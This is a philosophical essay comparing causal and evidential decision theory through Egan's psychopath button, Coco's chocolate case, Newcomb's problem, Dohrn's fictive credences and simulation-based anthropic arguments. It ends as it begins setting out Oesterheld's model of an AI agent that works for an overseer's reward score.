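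Andy Egan became a causal decision theorist because of cases like this, but then found others that he considered just as bad for CDT. In the best known, from *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005), Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them. But he is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would far rather live among psychopaths than die.

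Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, supplies some numbers. Dying is worth −1,000 to Paul, surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 100, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but it is 0.9 conditional on pressing. CDT uses the 0.05 and values pressing at

0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 100 = 45,

which beats 0. EDT uses the 0.9 and values pressing at −890.

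Egan thinks it is irrational to press. His general principle is that, of two options, you shouldn't choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, unless an unlikely outcome is good enough to be worth the gamble. CDT evaluates every act using the agent's current credences and ignores what the agent would learn from acting. This is why it gives good advice in Coco's case, but also why it violates Egan's principle. So EDT seems to give the wrong advice in Coco's case, and CDT seems to do so in Paul's.

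### Does CDT need rescuing?

Several philosophers deny that Egan has found a problem for CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's examples add nothing to any existing case against CDT, so anyone who kept CDT despite Newcomb's problem can keep it here too. Another defence is that Egan judges pressing the button under one description of Paul's situation, while CDT evaluates it under an incompatible one.

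Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, says that Egan applies CDT too early. A blackjack player who can look at her face-down card for free should do so before deciding whether to take another. Paul also has free evidence he hasn't used yet, which is that pressing currently looks good to him. Once he notices this, he should become more confident that he will press, and so that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. On Solomon's figures, this stops when Paul's credence that he is a psychopath reaches 1/11, where both acts are worth 0. Joyce thinks either act is then permissible. Schwarz likewise thinks CDT would leave a rational agent undecided, and unsure whether it is a psychopath.

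People who feel sure that Paul shouldn't press will find "either is fine" hard to accept. Joyce distrusts this feeling. He suggests that in a similar case, about shooting a tyrant, people may be favouring the status quo, and he reports that at least some become less comfortable with not shooting when the shot is framed as preventing a loss.

In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) gets a firmer answer from CDT by treating an agent's options as intentions. If Paul intended to press, he would become almost certain that he was a psychopath, see that his life was at stake, and change his mind. If he intended to refrain, he would have much less at stake and no need to reconsider. Since Paul can foresee all this, forming the intention to press would only waste effort, so CDT favours intending to refrain from the start. The argument depends on a particular account of when it is rational to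 reconsider an intention.

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that our judgements about both kinds of case make sense if agents should allow for uncertainty about which decision theory is right. Dohrn instead accepts the judgements and looks for one theory that fits them both. If Joyce or Bales is right, Dohrn has less reason to look for such a theory, but his diagnosis of EDT could still be correct.

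### When a feature misleads EDT

Dohrn's test asks about some feature F of the agent's situation, such as Coco's PMS. He says that F distorts an EDT comparison when three conditions hold:

1. F is causally independent of the acts.
2. The agent's credence in F is different for different acts.
3. F makes a difference to how the agent values the outcomes.

EDT distorts Coco's choice whether or not he has PMS. Dohrn gives Coco a credence in PMS of 0.9 if he eats the chocolate and 0.2 if he abstains. If Coco has PMS, EDT overvalues abstaining, because it evaluates abstaining as if he probably didn't have the condition. If he doesn't have PMS, EDT undervalues eating. Coco knows he would be making one of these mistakes, but he doesn't know which.

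We can measure the effect. A migraine is worth −100 to Coco and enjoying chocolate is worth 1. PMS always brings a migraine, and nothing else does. EDT then gives

Eating: 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × 1 = −89

Abstaining: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

Abstaining is ahead by 69. It gains 70 points from the difference between the two credences and loses 1 for the missed pleasure. But the 70 points assume a difference in Coco's condition between eating and abstaining, and he knows that his condition will be the same either way.

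Ordinary evidence can mislead people too. If you have a sore throat but no cold, you may be too confident that you have a cold. This risk is usually small, because sore throats normally come from colds. But Dohrn thinks the error is inevitable in Coco's case. To compare eating and abstaining, Coco has to treat both as good evidence, but he will do only one. The causal link between PMS and chocolate supports the evidence from what he actually does, but nothing supports the evidence from the other option.

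A committed follower of EDT can resist this argument. If Coco abstains, he probably doesn't have PMS, and if he eats, he probably does. Both statements are true, and he can believe both without making a mistake. To find a mistake, Dohrn has to imagine the act Coco rejects while holding Coco's actual condition fixed, as causal decision theorists do. The argument closely resembles the two-boxer's point about the friend who can see inside the opaque box. Dohrn admits borrowing from CDT, but he thinks an evidentialist can accept what he borrows on purely epistemic grounds, since nobody should knowingly let their evidence mislead them. I doubt this would persuade a one-boxer, but someone who already thinks Coco should eat the chocolate can use the test to identify which credences to change.

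### What the test says about Paul

Whether Paul is a psychopath is also independent of what he does, but whether he dies depends on it. Dohrn first considers a Paul who cares only about dying. If this Paul is a psychopath, EDT is right that pressing would probably kill him and refraining wouldn't. If he is not a psychopath, EDT exaggerates the danger of pressing. So EDT might mislead him, but he can't know in advance that it will. Dohrn sees this as a crucial difference from Coco.

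The three conditions don't capture this difference. They hold for a Paul who cares only about whether he dies, because being a psychopath makes pressing fatal and so affects its value. Someone who applied the conditions mechanically would replace Paul's credences, while someone who followed Dohrn's explanation might keep them. With Dohrn's figures, Paul should refrain on either reading, but the test alone doesn't make clear when an agent should stop using ordinary EDT.

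In his numerical example, Dohrn avoids the question by giving Paul a second concern. Paul also dislikes the thought of being a psychopath, whatever happens to him. For this concern, being a psychopath works just like PMS, and EDT wrongly treats the fact that refraining would be good news about Paul's character as a reason to refrain. Dohrn uses this to criticise a simpler proposal, to apply CDT to Newcomb cases and EDT to Egan's, because Paul's choice has elements of both.

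### The repair

The agent can't change what its acts cause, and changing its values would mean evaluating the acts by someone else's preferences. That leaves the unequal credences. For this one decision, Dohrn replaces them with "fictive" credences, which are the same for every act. If q is the common credence in F, the probabilities in the general formula for expected utility become

P_a(w) = q · p(w | F, a) + (1 − q) · p(w | not F, a).

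The repair removes only the act's role as evidence about F. The act can still affect the outcome through p(w | F, a). If Paul is a psychopath, pressing kills him and refraining doesn't.

By default, q is the plain average of the original conditional credences:

q = [C(F | a₁) + … + C(F | aₙ)] / n.

Dohrn defends this with a principle of indifference. Any of the conditional credences might be the misleading one, so the agent should treat them alike. An agent worried about a particular danger may move q towards the credence that makes the danger look more likely.

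Fictive credences are strange because they are neither the credences an agent actually has nor those the agent should have. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, describes and disputes a common assumption that decision theory is concerned only with actual credences. Dohrn accepts that fictive credences don't do justice to the agent's evidence, so he restricts them to a single decision. Coco keeps his earlier beliefs about his PMS and uses his real credences for everything else.

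For Coco, the average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55, and the values become

Eating: 0.55 × (−99) + 0.45 × 1 = −54

Abstaining: 0.55 × (−100) + 0.45 × 0 = −55

Eating is now better by 1, which is what the chocolate is worth to him.

Dohrn gives Paul the same credences, 0.9 if he presses and 0.2 if he refrains. Being a psychopath is worth −10, dying −100, and surviving in a world without psychopaths 20. The repaired values are

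Pressing: 0.55 × (−110) + 0.45 × 20 = −51.5

Refraining: 0.55 × (−10) + 0.45 × 0 = −5.5

So Paul shouldn't press, as Egan thought. Dohrn also works out a cautious version in which Paul uses 0.9 for both acts.

| Agent and credences | Credence in F if he eats or presses | Credence in F if he abstains or refrains | Value of eating or pressing | Value of abstaining or refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
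| Coco, EDT | 0.9 | 0.2 | −89 | −20 |
| Coco, average | 0.55 | 0.55 | −54 | −55 |
| Paul, EDT | 0.9 | 0.2 | −97 | −2 |
| Paul, average | 0.55 | 0.55 | −51.5 | −5.5 |
| Paul, cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | −97 | −9 |

### Newcomb's problem comes out as two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, F is the presence of the million in the opaque box. The agent's choice can't affect F, but the agent's credence in it differs between the acts, and it makes a large difference to the payoff. EDT undervalues taking both boxes if the million is there and overvalues taking one if it isn't. Averaging the two credences gives 0.5 for both acts, as in the earlier calculation for EDT with equal credences, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

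Any common credence, not just the average, gives two-boxing the same lead, just as it always puts eating ahead by 1 for Coco. Dohrn says that his proposal might be partly revisionary if people's judgements about Newcomb's problem vary with the payoffs, and he mentions that his allowance for risk could soften this. But no choice of q can favour one box as long as the credences are equal.

Dohrn's repair also draws fewer distinctions than Spohn's and Yudkowsky's graphs, which depend on what the predictor responds to. His repair requires only that the contents of the box don't causally depend on the act. However, he sets aside a reading on which the problem is a game between two people and the predictor is reliable because it knows the agent's dominant strategy. He suspects that on this reading the agent could work out which of its conditional credences to trust.

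### Does the repair differ from CDT?

Once the agent uses the same credence q in F for every act, it does the same calculation as a CDT agent whose credence in F is q. The two theories can therefore disagree only when the best act depends on how likely F is, as it does for Paul but not for Coco or in Newcomb's problem.

On Dohrn's figures, pressing is worth 20 − 130q and refraining is worth −10q, so pressing is better only if q is below 1/6. Dohrn rejects the obvious choice for q, Paul's unconditional credence that he is a psychopath, on the grounds that it would lead Paul to press. But Dohrn sets that credence at 0.25. The value of pressing under CDT is then −12.5 and that of refraining is −2.5, so under CDT Paul should not press either.

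A different prior wouldn't help. Paul's unconditional credence that he is a psychopath has to be an average of 0.9 and 0.2, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to press or refrain, so it is at least 0.2, which is above 1/6. CDT therefore gives the right answer in Dohrn's example, and Paul's choice is stable. Even if he becomes sure that he will refrain, his credence falls only to 0.2, and refraining is still better, at −2 against −6.

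With Solomon's figures, the theories do give different advice. Pressing is worth 100 − 1,100q, so it beats refraining if q is below 1/11. CDT uses 0.05 and favours pressing. (Strictly, q is exactly 0.05 only if Paul is certain he won't press, but if q is 0.06, which means he gives pressing a chance of about 1%, pressing is still worth 34.) Dohrn's theory uses the average, (0.9 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.475, which makes pressing worth −422.5. So Dohrn was right that his theory can avoid CDT's advice in Egan's cases, although his own example doesn't show it.

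Dohrn also argues for looking beyond the unconditional credence because it reflects the agent's evidence before acting, while the conditional credences reflect the evidence the agent will have afterwards. An addition to Coco's story supports him. Suppose Coco decides at the same time whether to eat the chocolate and whether to take a pill that prevents migraine. Taking the pill lowers his utility by 30 and gives no evidence about whether he has PMS. With Coco's unconditional credence of 0.25, the pill's expected benefit is only 25, so CDT recommends eating the chocolate without taking the pill. But after eating, Coco will be 90% confident that he has PMS and will wish he had taken the pill. For simultaneous choices, Dohrn averages the conditional credences over all the combinations of options. This gives 0.55, so the pill's expected benefit is 55, and Coco takes it with his chocolate.

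But if the pill costs 70, the average is too low, and Coco again goes without a pill that he will value at 90 once he has eaten. The average isn't the credence he will have after either act. Joyce's version of CDT would do better, because Coco's credence in PMS rises towards 0.9 as he leans towards eating, and he takes the pill at either price.

### Counting the acts

The average depends on how many acts the agent distinguishes. Refraining isn't really a single act, since Paul could go home, read a book, phone a friend, take a walk or stand looking at the button. If these count as five acts, the average includes five credences for refraining and only one for pressing.

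This can't change the answer on Dohrn's figures, because no average of 0.9 and 0.2 falls below 1/6. But 0.2 is a lot for someone who leaves the button alone. Suppose that refrainers are psychopaths only 1% of the time, however they refrain, and keep everything else the same:

| Ways of refraining | Average credence | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | −39.15 | −4.55 |
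| 4 | 0.188 | −4.44 | −1.88 |
| 5 | 0.158 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

With five ways of refraining, Paul should press, even though nothing about the button, his evidence or his values has changed. If he then notices that he could press with either hand, the average rises to 0.264 and he should refrain again. The advice in Solomon's case is more robust, but twenty ways of refraining are enough to reverse it.

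The problem comes from the principle of indifference, which has to be applied to a list of acts. Plain EDT doesn't have this problem, because it evaluates each act using the credence conditional on that act, and neither does CDT, because its credence in F doesn't refer to the acts.

Weighting each conditional credence by how likely the agent is to perform the act would solve this problem, but it would turn the theory back into CDT. Splitting refraining into five acts would make no difference, since their probabilities add up to the probability of refraining. But by the law of total probability, the weighted average would be the agent's unconditional credence in F. Dohrn rules out such weighting in any case.

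Another remedy is to take the midpoint between the highest and the lowest credence. Adding more ways of refraining then has no effect, but adding a single unusual act can change which option is best. Suppose the credences are 0.3 for pressing and 0.05 for refraining. The midpoint is 0.175, and on Dohrn's payoffs Paul refrains. Now add an act that almost no psychopath would perform, with a credence of 0.01. The midpoint falls to 0.155 and pressing beats refraining, even if Paul would never consider the new act.

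A similar difficulty affects Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which also tries to satisfy both intuitions. It scores an act by how much better or worse it is than the average of the available acts in each state, and weights the states by their probability given the act. Schwarz's blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* discusses a version of the button case with a third option that is worse than both pressing and refraining whether or not Paul is a psychopath. Adding this option changes the averages so that pressing scores higher than refraining. Wedgwood replies that "insane" options should be left out before averaging. That wouldn't help Dohrn, because going home and reading a book are not insane options.

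### How free is the choice of credence?

Dohrn's theory firmly requires only that the fictive credences be equal. He doesn't say how far an agent may depart from the average, and he stays neutral on whether rationality determines this or leaves it to the agent. He regards this flexibility as an advantage over rules such as maximin, which always picks the act with the best worst case, because it lets an agent take risk into account without ignoring probabilities altogether.

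For Coco and in Newcomb's problem the freedom is harmless, since every common credence gives the same advice. In Egan's cases it can decide the answer. On Solomon's figures, we can ask how valuable a world without psychopaths would have to be before Paul should press, if dying is worth −1,000:

| Common credence | Where it comes from | Value of pressing | Benefit needed to justify pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
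| 0.05 | Paul's unconditional credence | 45 | about 53 |
| 0.475 | Average | −422.5 | about 905 |
| 0.9 | Credence if he presses | −890 | 9,000 |

The benefit needed in the last row is about 170 times that in the first. All three rows satisfy the requirement of equal credences, so someone who already wants particular advice can usually find a credence that supports it.

Dohrn suggests that Paul may reasonably choose the higher credence, because he dies if he uses too low a credence and is a psychopath, but only misses a moderate benefit if he uses too high a credence and isn't one. But Paul's utilities already include how bad it would be to die, so raising the probability of death for that reason looks like counting it twice. Dohrn answers that choosing the wrong fictive credence is a separate risk, which ordinary attitudes to risk don't cover.

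Solomon shows how to be cautious without touching the credences. He uses a form of CDT, based on work by the philosopher Lara Buchak, that starts from an act's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. If the agent squares that chance, pressing is worth

−1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25,

and Paul refrains even though his credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.05. This changes CDT's rule, so it isn't a variant in the sense used here. But an agent's attitude to risk has to fit its other choices as well, so it is harder to adjust for the sake of one answer than a credence the agent discards after a single decision.

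A better reason than caution for Paul to use 0.9 is that it does what Dohrn wanted the repair to do, which is to cancel the good news about Paul's character while keeping the danger of pressing. On Dohrn's figures, EDT favors refraining by 95 points, 7 of which come from the good news. A common credence of 0.9 removes exactly those 7 points, leaving a lead of 88. Using the average reduces the lead to 46, because averaging also makes pressing look much less deadly than Paul would think it was if he pressed.

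This works because being a psychopath makes only one of Paul's acts dangerous. Solomon also recounts an older story in which Death has an appointment with you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo and reliably predicts where you will be. A high credence that Death will be in Damascus makes staying there look dangerous and fleeing to Aleppo look safe, while a low credence does the reverse, so neither credence is the cautious choice. Their average is one half, which leaves you indifferent between the two cities, as EDT does.

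Dohrn briefly considers using every common credence between the lowest and the highest conditional credence, instead of choosing one. He rejects this because he thinks it wouldn't give a definite answer for Coco or Paul, but on his own figures it gives one for both. Eating is better for Coco at every value, and refraining is better for Paul at every value between 0.2 and 0.9. The answer also stays the same however many ways of refraining Paul distinguishes. On Solomon's figures the range runs from 0.05 to 0.9, which includes values on both sides of 1/11, so the requirement of equal credences doesn't settle whether Paul should press.

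## Correcting credences for self-knowledge or for being simulated

Dohrn asks Coco and Paul to decide with credences they don't hold. Other philosophers have tried to get better advice from the credences an agent would hold if it took account of everything it knows about itself. Some conclude that EDT agrees with CDT once the agent takes account of what it knows about its own beliefs and desires. Others conclude that CDT can recommend taking one box if the agent doubts whether it is a simulation.

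### Knowing your own beliefs and desires

The original tickle defence needs a noticeable sensation that goes with the gene. Eells replaced the sensation with something he thought a reflective agent always has, a full description of its own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this description the "metatickle". Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out his argument for the smoking gene. Writing T for the metatickle, it runs:

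1. The gene can influence a rational agent's choice only by giving the agent certain beliefs and desires.
2. So, given those beliefs and desires, the gene makes no further difference to the act: p(smoke | T, gene) = p(smoke | T, no gene).
3. The agent knows its own beliefs and desires, so p(T) = 1 and T drops out: p(smoke | gene) = p(smoke | no gene).
4. Independence runs both ways, so p(gene | smoke) = p(gene | abstain).
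5. Smoking is linked to cancer only through the gene, so the act is no evidence about cancer either, and EDT recommends smoking.

To see this in numbers, take 1,000 people, half of whom carry the gene. Suppose that 400 of the carriers crave cigarettes, as do 100 of the others. Whatever their genes, 90% of those with the craving smoke and 10% of those without it do. All carriers get cancer and nobody else does. With the utilities from the medical Newcomb case, EDT gives:

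| What the agent knows | Chance of the gene if it smokes | Chance of the gene if it abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statistics | 0.74 | 0.26 | −6.4 | −2.6 |
| That it has the craving | 0.8 | 0.8 | −7 | −8 |

Noticing the craving is bad news, but after that the act adds no further news, and smoking comes out ahead by 1.

The argument depends on the first and third steps. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, a 1988 paper that rejects the view that CDT is superfluous, lists a version of the first step among the key ideas of Eells's defence. In this version, a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and the agent knows this. The first step would fail if a gene made people light up absent-mindedly, and the third would fail if an agent couldn't tell how strong its craving was.

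David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that CDT is demanding too, since its followers have to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that we should compare the best version of each theory. That is reasonable for comparing ideals, but an EDT agent with poor introspection will still give up smoking without any benefit, while CDT's advice to smoke doesn't depend on introspection.

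### How thinking might break the correlation

The same argument favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem if whatever the predictor detected affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Huttegger thinks the main gap in the argument is that Eells doesn't explain how the agent comes to know these beliefs and desires, or whether they are the ones it has at the start or the end of deliberation. Jeffrey chose the end. This requires an explanation of how an agent that at first treats its act as evidence about the million can stop doing so just by thinking.

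Let g be the agent's credence in the million given one-boxing minus its credence given two-boxing. As in the earlier calculations, EDT favours one box whenever g is above 0.001. Brian Skyrms modelled an agent that leans further towards whichever act currently looks better, with g shrinking to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. For illustration, suppose g = 3.2q(1 − q), where q is the agent's credence that it will take both boxes. When the agent is undecided, g is 0.8, so it leans towards one box, and q and g both fall. When q reaches about 0.0003, g is 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If q falls any lower, two-boxing looks better and q rises again. So the agent remains almost sure of one-boxing but, in Skyrms's words, quoted by Huttegger, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It ends up certain of two-boxing only if it starts more than 99.97% confident of it.

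Eells responded by adding the agent's urgency to decide, which would push it out of such indecision. Huttegger objects that this makes the choice depend on a trait that isn't reflected in the agent's preferences, so the result is a new decision theory. He instead lets g shrink as deliberation proceeds, whichever act the agent is leaning towards, because the agent learns how it makes choices as it thinks. Suppose g starts at 0.8 and halves at each stage. The agent leans towards one box at first, but after ten halvings g is below 0.0008 and two-boxing looks better. Since g never grows again, the agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both boxes. Skyrms's agent stops when the acts look equally good, but Huttegger sees no reason to stop while the act is still evidence about the million, since the agent might learn more by thinking further.

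Huttegger claims only that deliberation removes the correlation for an agent that acts with "integrity", meaning that its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule it endorses. If you believe that the predictor knows more about how you choose than you can find out by reflection, g may stay large and EDT may still favour taking one box. Huttegger regards this as the uncomfortable position of someone who doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent. But that belief is also natural if the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who think hard.

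The two cases also require very different amounts of self-knowledge. In the medical case, where smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of -10, EDT favours smoking once the difference in the chance of cancer falls from 0.6 to below 0.1. In Newcomb's problem, the difference has to fall from 0.8 to below 0.001 before EDT favours two-boxing. The tickle defence is therefore much more convincing for the smoker, because EDT can favour smoking even when some correlation remains.

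Khan shows that Huttegger's model doesn't reliably reconcile the two theories when neither act dominates. In her version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Let a be the credence that Death will be in Aleppo if you stay, and b the credence that he will be there if you flee:

Staying: 10a

Fleeing: 9(1 − b) − b = 9 − 10b

Staying is better if a + b is above 0.9. If Death is right 99% of the time, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99, so staying is slightly better. Huttegger's model requires a and b to converge but doesn't specify the value they converge to. Khan finds it most plausible that they converge to their average, since there is no reason to favor either one. Their sum then stays at 1, and the agent becomes certain that it will stay. A deliberating CDT agent instead ends with a 0.474 probability of fleeing. The EDT agent would end with the same probability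 only if its deliberation followed a very particular path.

Khan's average is also Dohrn's default fictive credence. An agent that arrives at it by deliberating can call it a real credence, but it chooses the average for the same reason Dohrn gives, which is that nothing favours either original credence.

### Abstaining to avoid bad news

Huw Price defended EDT by questioning whether the statistics about chocolate and PMS apply to Coco. As *Egan and Agents* presents the argument, many people who don't eat chocolate aren't tempted by it. Coco is tempted, and would abstain only to avoid doing something correlated with PMS. That motive would explain his abstaining whether or not he has PMS. An agent should use all its relevant evidence, so Coco needs his credence in PMS given that he abstains for this reason, and he can't get it from statistics about ordinary abstainers. Price concludes that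 Coco should leave the correlation out of his decision, as he leaves out everything else he can't assess. Coco still knows that he would enjoy the chocolate, so he should eat it.

Dohrn replies that, by the same argument, Paul should press the button. Paul would refrain partly to avoid the news that he is a psychopath, and he has no statistics about people who refrain for that reason. Dohrn thinks Price goes too far, because only the credence conditional on abstaining is unknown. If Coco eats the chocolate, he probably has PMS, since PMS would explain why he values it so highly. Whatever his motive, Paul knows that refraining will keep him alive.

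Let x be the unknown credence that Coco has PMS if he abstains, or that Paul is a psychopath if he refrains. On Dohrn's figures, eating is worth −89 to Coco and abstaining is worth −100x, so EDT favours abstaining if x is below 0.89. Pressing is worth −97 to Paul and refraining is worth −10x, which is never below −10. So Paul can decide against pressing without knowing x, and Dohrn is right that accepting Price's point about motives needn't lead Paul to press.

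The verdict in Coco's case depends on x. Ignoring the correlation means setting x equal to the credence conditional on eating, as Dohrn does. Dohrn therefore recommends fictive credences here too, perhaps with more weight on the known credence of 0.9. Price also supports the equality, on the grounds that someone making a genuine decision must assume that the decision depends only on their beliefs and desires. But this brings back the assumption that Eells needed.

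Price (2011) later looked for a compromise in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, which treats the constraint that an agent's causal beliefs place on its conditional credences as part of what causation means. In a version of Newcomb's problem where Satan predicts the choice with 99% accuracy, Price recommends taking one box because causation is strange in such a case. In more realistic cases he agrees with causal decision theorists. EDT and CDT then give the same advice, but a two-boxer may object, as Price expects, that he has only changed the meaning of "cause".

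### Does choosing count as intervening?

Glymour and Meek trace the dispute between CDT and EDT to whether a choice counts as an intervention. On their proposal, an agent that represents itself as intervening gets CDT's answer, and one that doesn't gets EDT's. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that they don't say which view an agent should adopt.

An agent might also be unsure whether its act is an intervention. Suppose it has credence r that it is intervening, whichever act it performs, and that the million has probability 0.5 in that case. Otherwise, the million has its usual probability of 0.9 with one box and 0.1 with two. The chance of the million is then 0.8(1 − r) higher with one box than with two, so two-boxing, which CDT recommends, has the higher expected value only if r is above 0.99875.

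It is hard to see what could justify such certainty. In the blog post *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz objects that "intervention" is a technical term for an event that sets the act independently of its usual causes, and a genuine choice need not be one. In Newcomb's problem, the natural hypothesis is that the agent's disposition causes its act in the normal way. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions even though prior causes settle what they do. A defender of CDT can still use do(a) to calculate, but then the agent no longer needs to believe that an intervention takes place, and the factual disagreement that Glymour and Meek describe disappears.

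### You might be the simulation

CDT can also give different advice if the agent is unsure who it is. Suppose the predictor works by running a detailed simulation of the agent in front of the boxes, and the simulated agent sees exactly what the real one sees. You can't then tell which of the two you are. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what CDT recommends if your credence in each is one half. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so it is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If you are real, the contents are already fixed and taking one box costs you $1,000. The expected advantage of one box is

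0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

If s is your credence that you are the simulation, CDT recommends taking one box whenever s × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × 1,000, that is, when s is above 1/1,001.

This calculation uses only ordinary causation. Its agent influences either the act or the prediction, without knowing which, whereas Yudkowsky's agent sets both together. The calculation also assumes that the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets, since a simulation that cared only about itself would have no reason to forgo anything.

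The agent must also be unable to tell the two situations apart. If Yudkowsky's Andy can't see a clock, he may be the copy that the experimenters put through the choice after 7 a.m., and CDT recommends taking one box. If he can see that it is 8 a.m. and knows the schedule, he knows he is the original, and CDT recommends taking both. If the predictor used a personality test, the agent can't be a simulation, because there wasn't one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, even a prediction in someone else's mind. That would extend the argument to more predictors, but it is much harder to believe than the claim that one might be an exact simulation.

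With a less accurate predictor, the agent also has to decide how to count its possible selves. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. There is therefore one instance of the agent on heads and two on tails. This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell the wakings apart. "Halfers" keep their credence in heads at one half, while "thirders" give equal credence to each of the three instances.

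| Method | Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of one box under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | about $332,667 |

Both methods favour one box here, but the general results that follow rely on thirding.

### When such credences justify the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can always justify the policy that is best in advance if the agent has suitable credences about who it is. A policy is an act or a random mixture of acts. The best policy has the highest expected utility when the agent treats its policy as evidence about everything that depends on it. This is EDT's standard applied to policies. CDT permits a policy if an agent that expects to follow it would have no reason to do anything else.

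In their main results, CDT permits a policy π exactly when no small shift towards any act a would increase the expected utility in advance:

∂E(u | π) / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a.

The best policy always passes this test, since no shift can improve it. But other policies can pass too, as one of their examples shows. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to choose on two occasions and forgets the first. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

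F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Six of the seven instances of Dorothea are then simulations, so her credence in being one is 6/7. CDT permits her three policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
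| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to Dorothea, but the second is the worst. So the theorem guarantees that CDT permits the best policy, but not that a CDT agent will choose it.

How much Cooper and colleagues can prove depends on the function that connects the agent's policy to the behaviour of a predictor or a twin:

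| How the other party's behaviour depends on the agent's policy | What follows |
|---|---|
| As a polynomial with no negative coefficients | An exact model with finitely many simulations exists, and CDT permits the best policy |
| Continuously | In ever closer simulation models, CDT permits policies that approach the best ones |
| Differentiably, so that the function has a well-defined slope everywhere | Suitable credences exist without an explicit simulation model, and CDT permits the best policy |
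| With sudden jumps | In some problems, no reasonable credences make CDT permit the best policy |

The polynomial condition reflects how a predictor learns from simulations. If the predictor runs the agent a fixed number of times and reacts to what it sees, the probability of each reaction is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts.

Their counterexample for sudden jumps involves a bottle of wine that a predictor has poisoned if there was any positive probability that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy believes that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain it 1. If it is somehow part of the predictor, its act makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. Any positive credence in being the real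 agent therefore gives it a reason to drink.

The results also require the different instances of the agent to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in the box that a simulation of the agent didn't take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. An agent whose coin tosses are independent of the simulation's can pick a box at random and expect to gain $0.50. If its tosses always match the simulation's, any box it buys will be empty, so the best policy is to decline. But if it expects to decline, it thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $3, so CDT recommends paying for one.

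Even when these conditions hold, the credences may be hard to regard as the agent's real ones. For example, an agent that can see its own shoes can still have some credence in being a twin whose shoes are a different colour. Cooper and colleagues openly look for beliefs that justify good policies, so their general method is closer to Dohrn's fictive credences than to the doubt of someone who might really be a simulation.

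They also leave open why something depends on the agent's policy. In the medical Newcomb case, smokers have no reason to think they might be a gene, so the literal simulation argument leaves CDT's advice to smoke unchanged. But if the general model includes the gene among the things that depend on the agent's policy, abstaining becomes the best policy in advance, and the credences that justify one-boxing also justify abstaining.

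## Checking whether a theorem carries over: an agent rewarded by an overseer

Decision theorists usually prove their results for plain CDT or EDT, so someone who prefers a variant has to check whether its new graph or new credences break a step of the proof. A theorem Oesterheld published in 2019 is a good test case. The proof is short, and Oesterheld says the result extends easily to the variants of Yudkowsky, Fisher, Spohn and Dohrn, but doesn't work through any of them.

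### An agent that works for a score

The theorem is about AI systems that act to earn rewards. Oesterheld models such a system as an "approval-directed agent", which chooses whichever act will earn it the highest score from an overseer. The overseer may be a human supervisor or a piece of software attached to the agent. The agent makes a single decision and already has a model of the world. (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study agents that are still learning.)

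The causal graph has six variables:

| Variable | What it stands for | What influences it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Past | The part of history that influences the agent | Nothing in the graph |
| Act | What the agent does | The past |
| Future | The part of history that the act influences | The act, among other things |
| Observation | What the overseer sees of the world | Any part of history |
| Private information | What only the overseer knows about how to set the reward | Nothing in the graph |
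| Reward | The score | The act, the observation and the private information |

The overseer's private information may be about the utility function. For example, a human supervisor might hold values that nobody can express in a form the agent's software could use. The overseer also knows everything the agent knows and always sees the agent's act.

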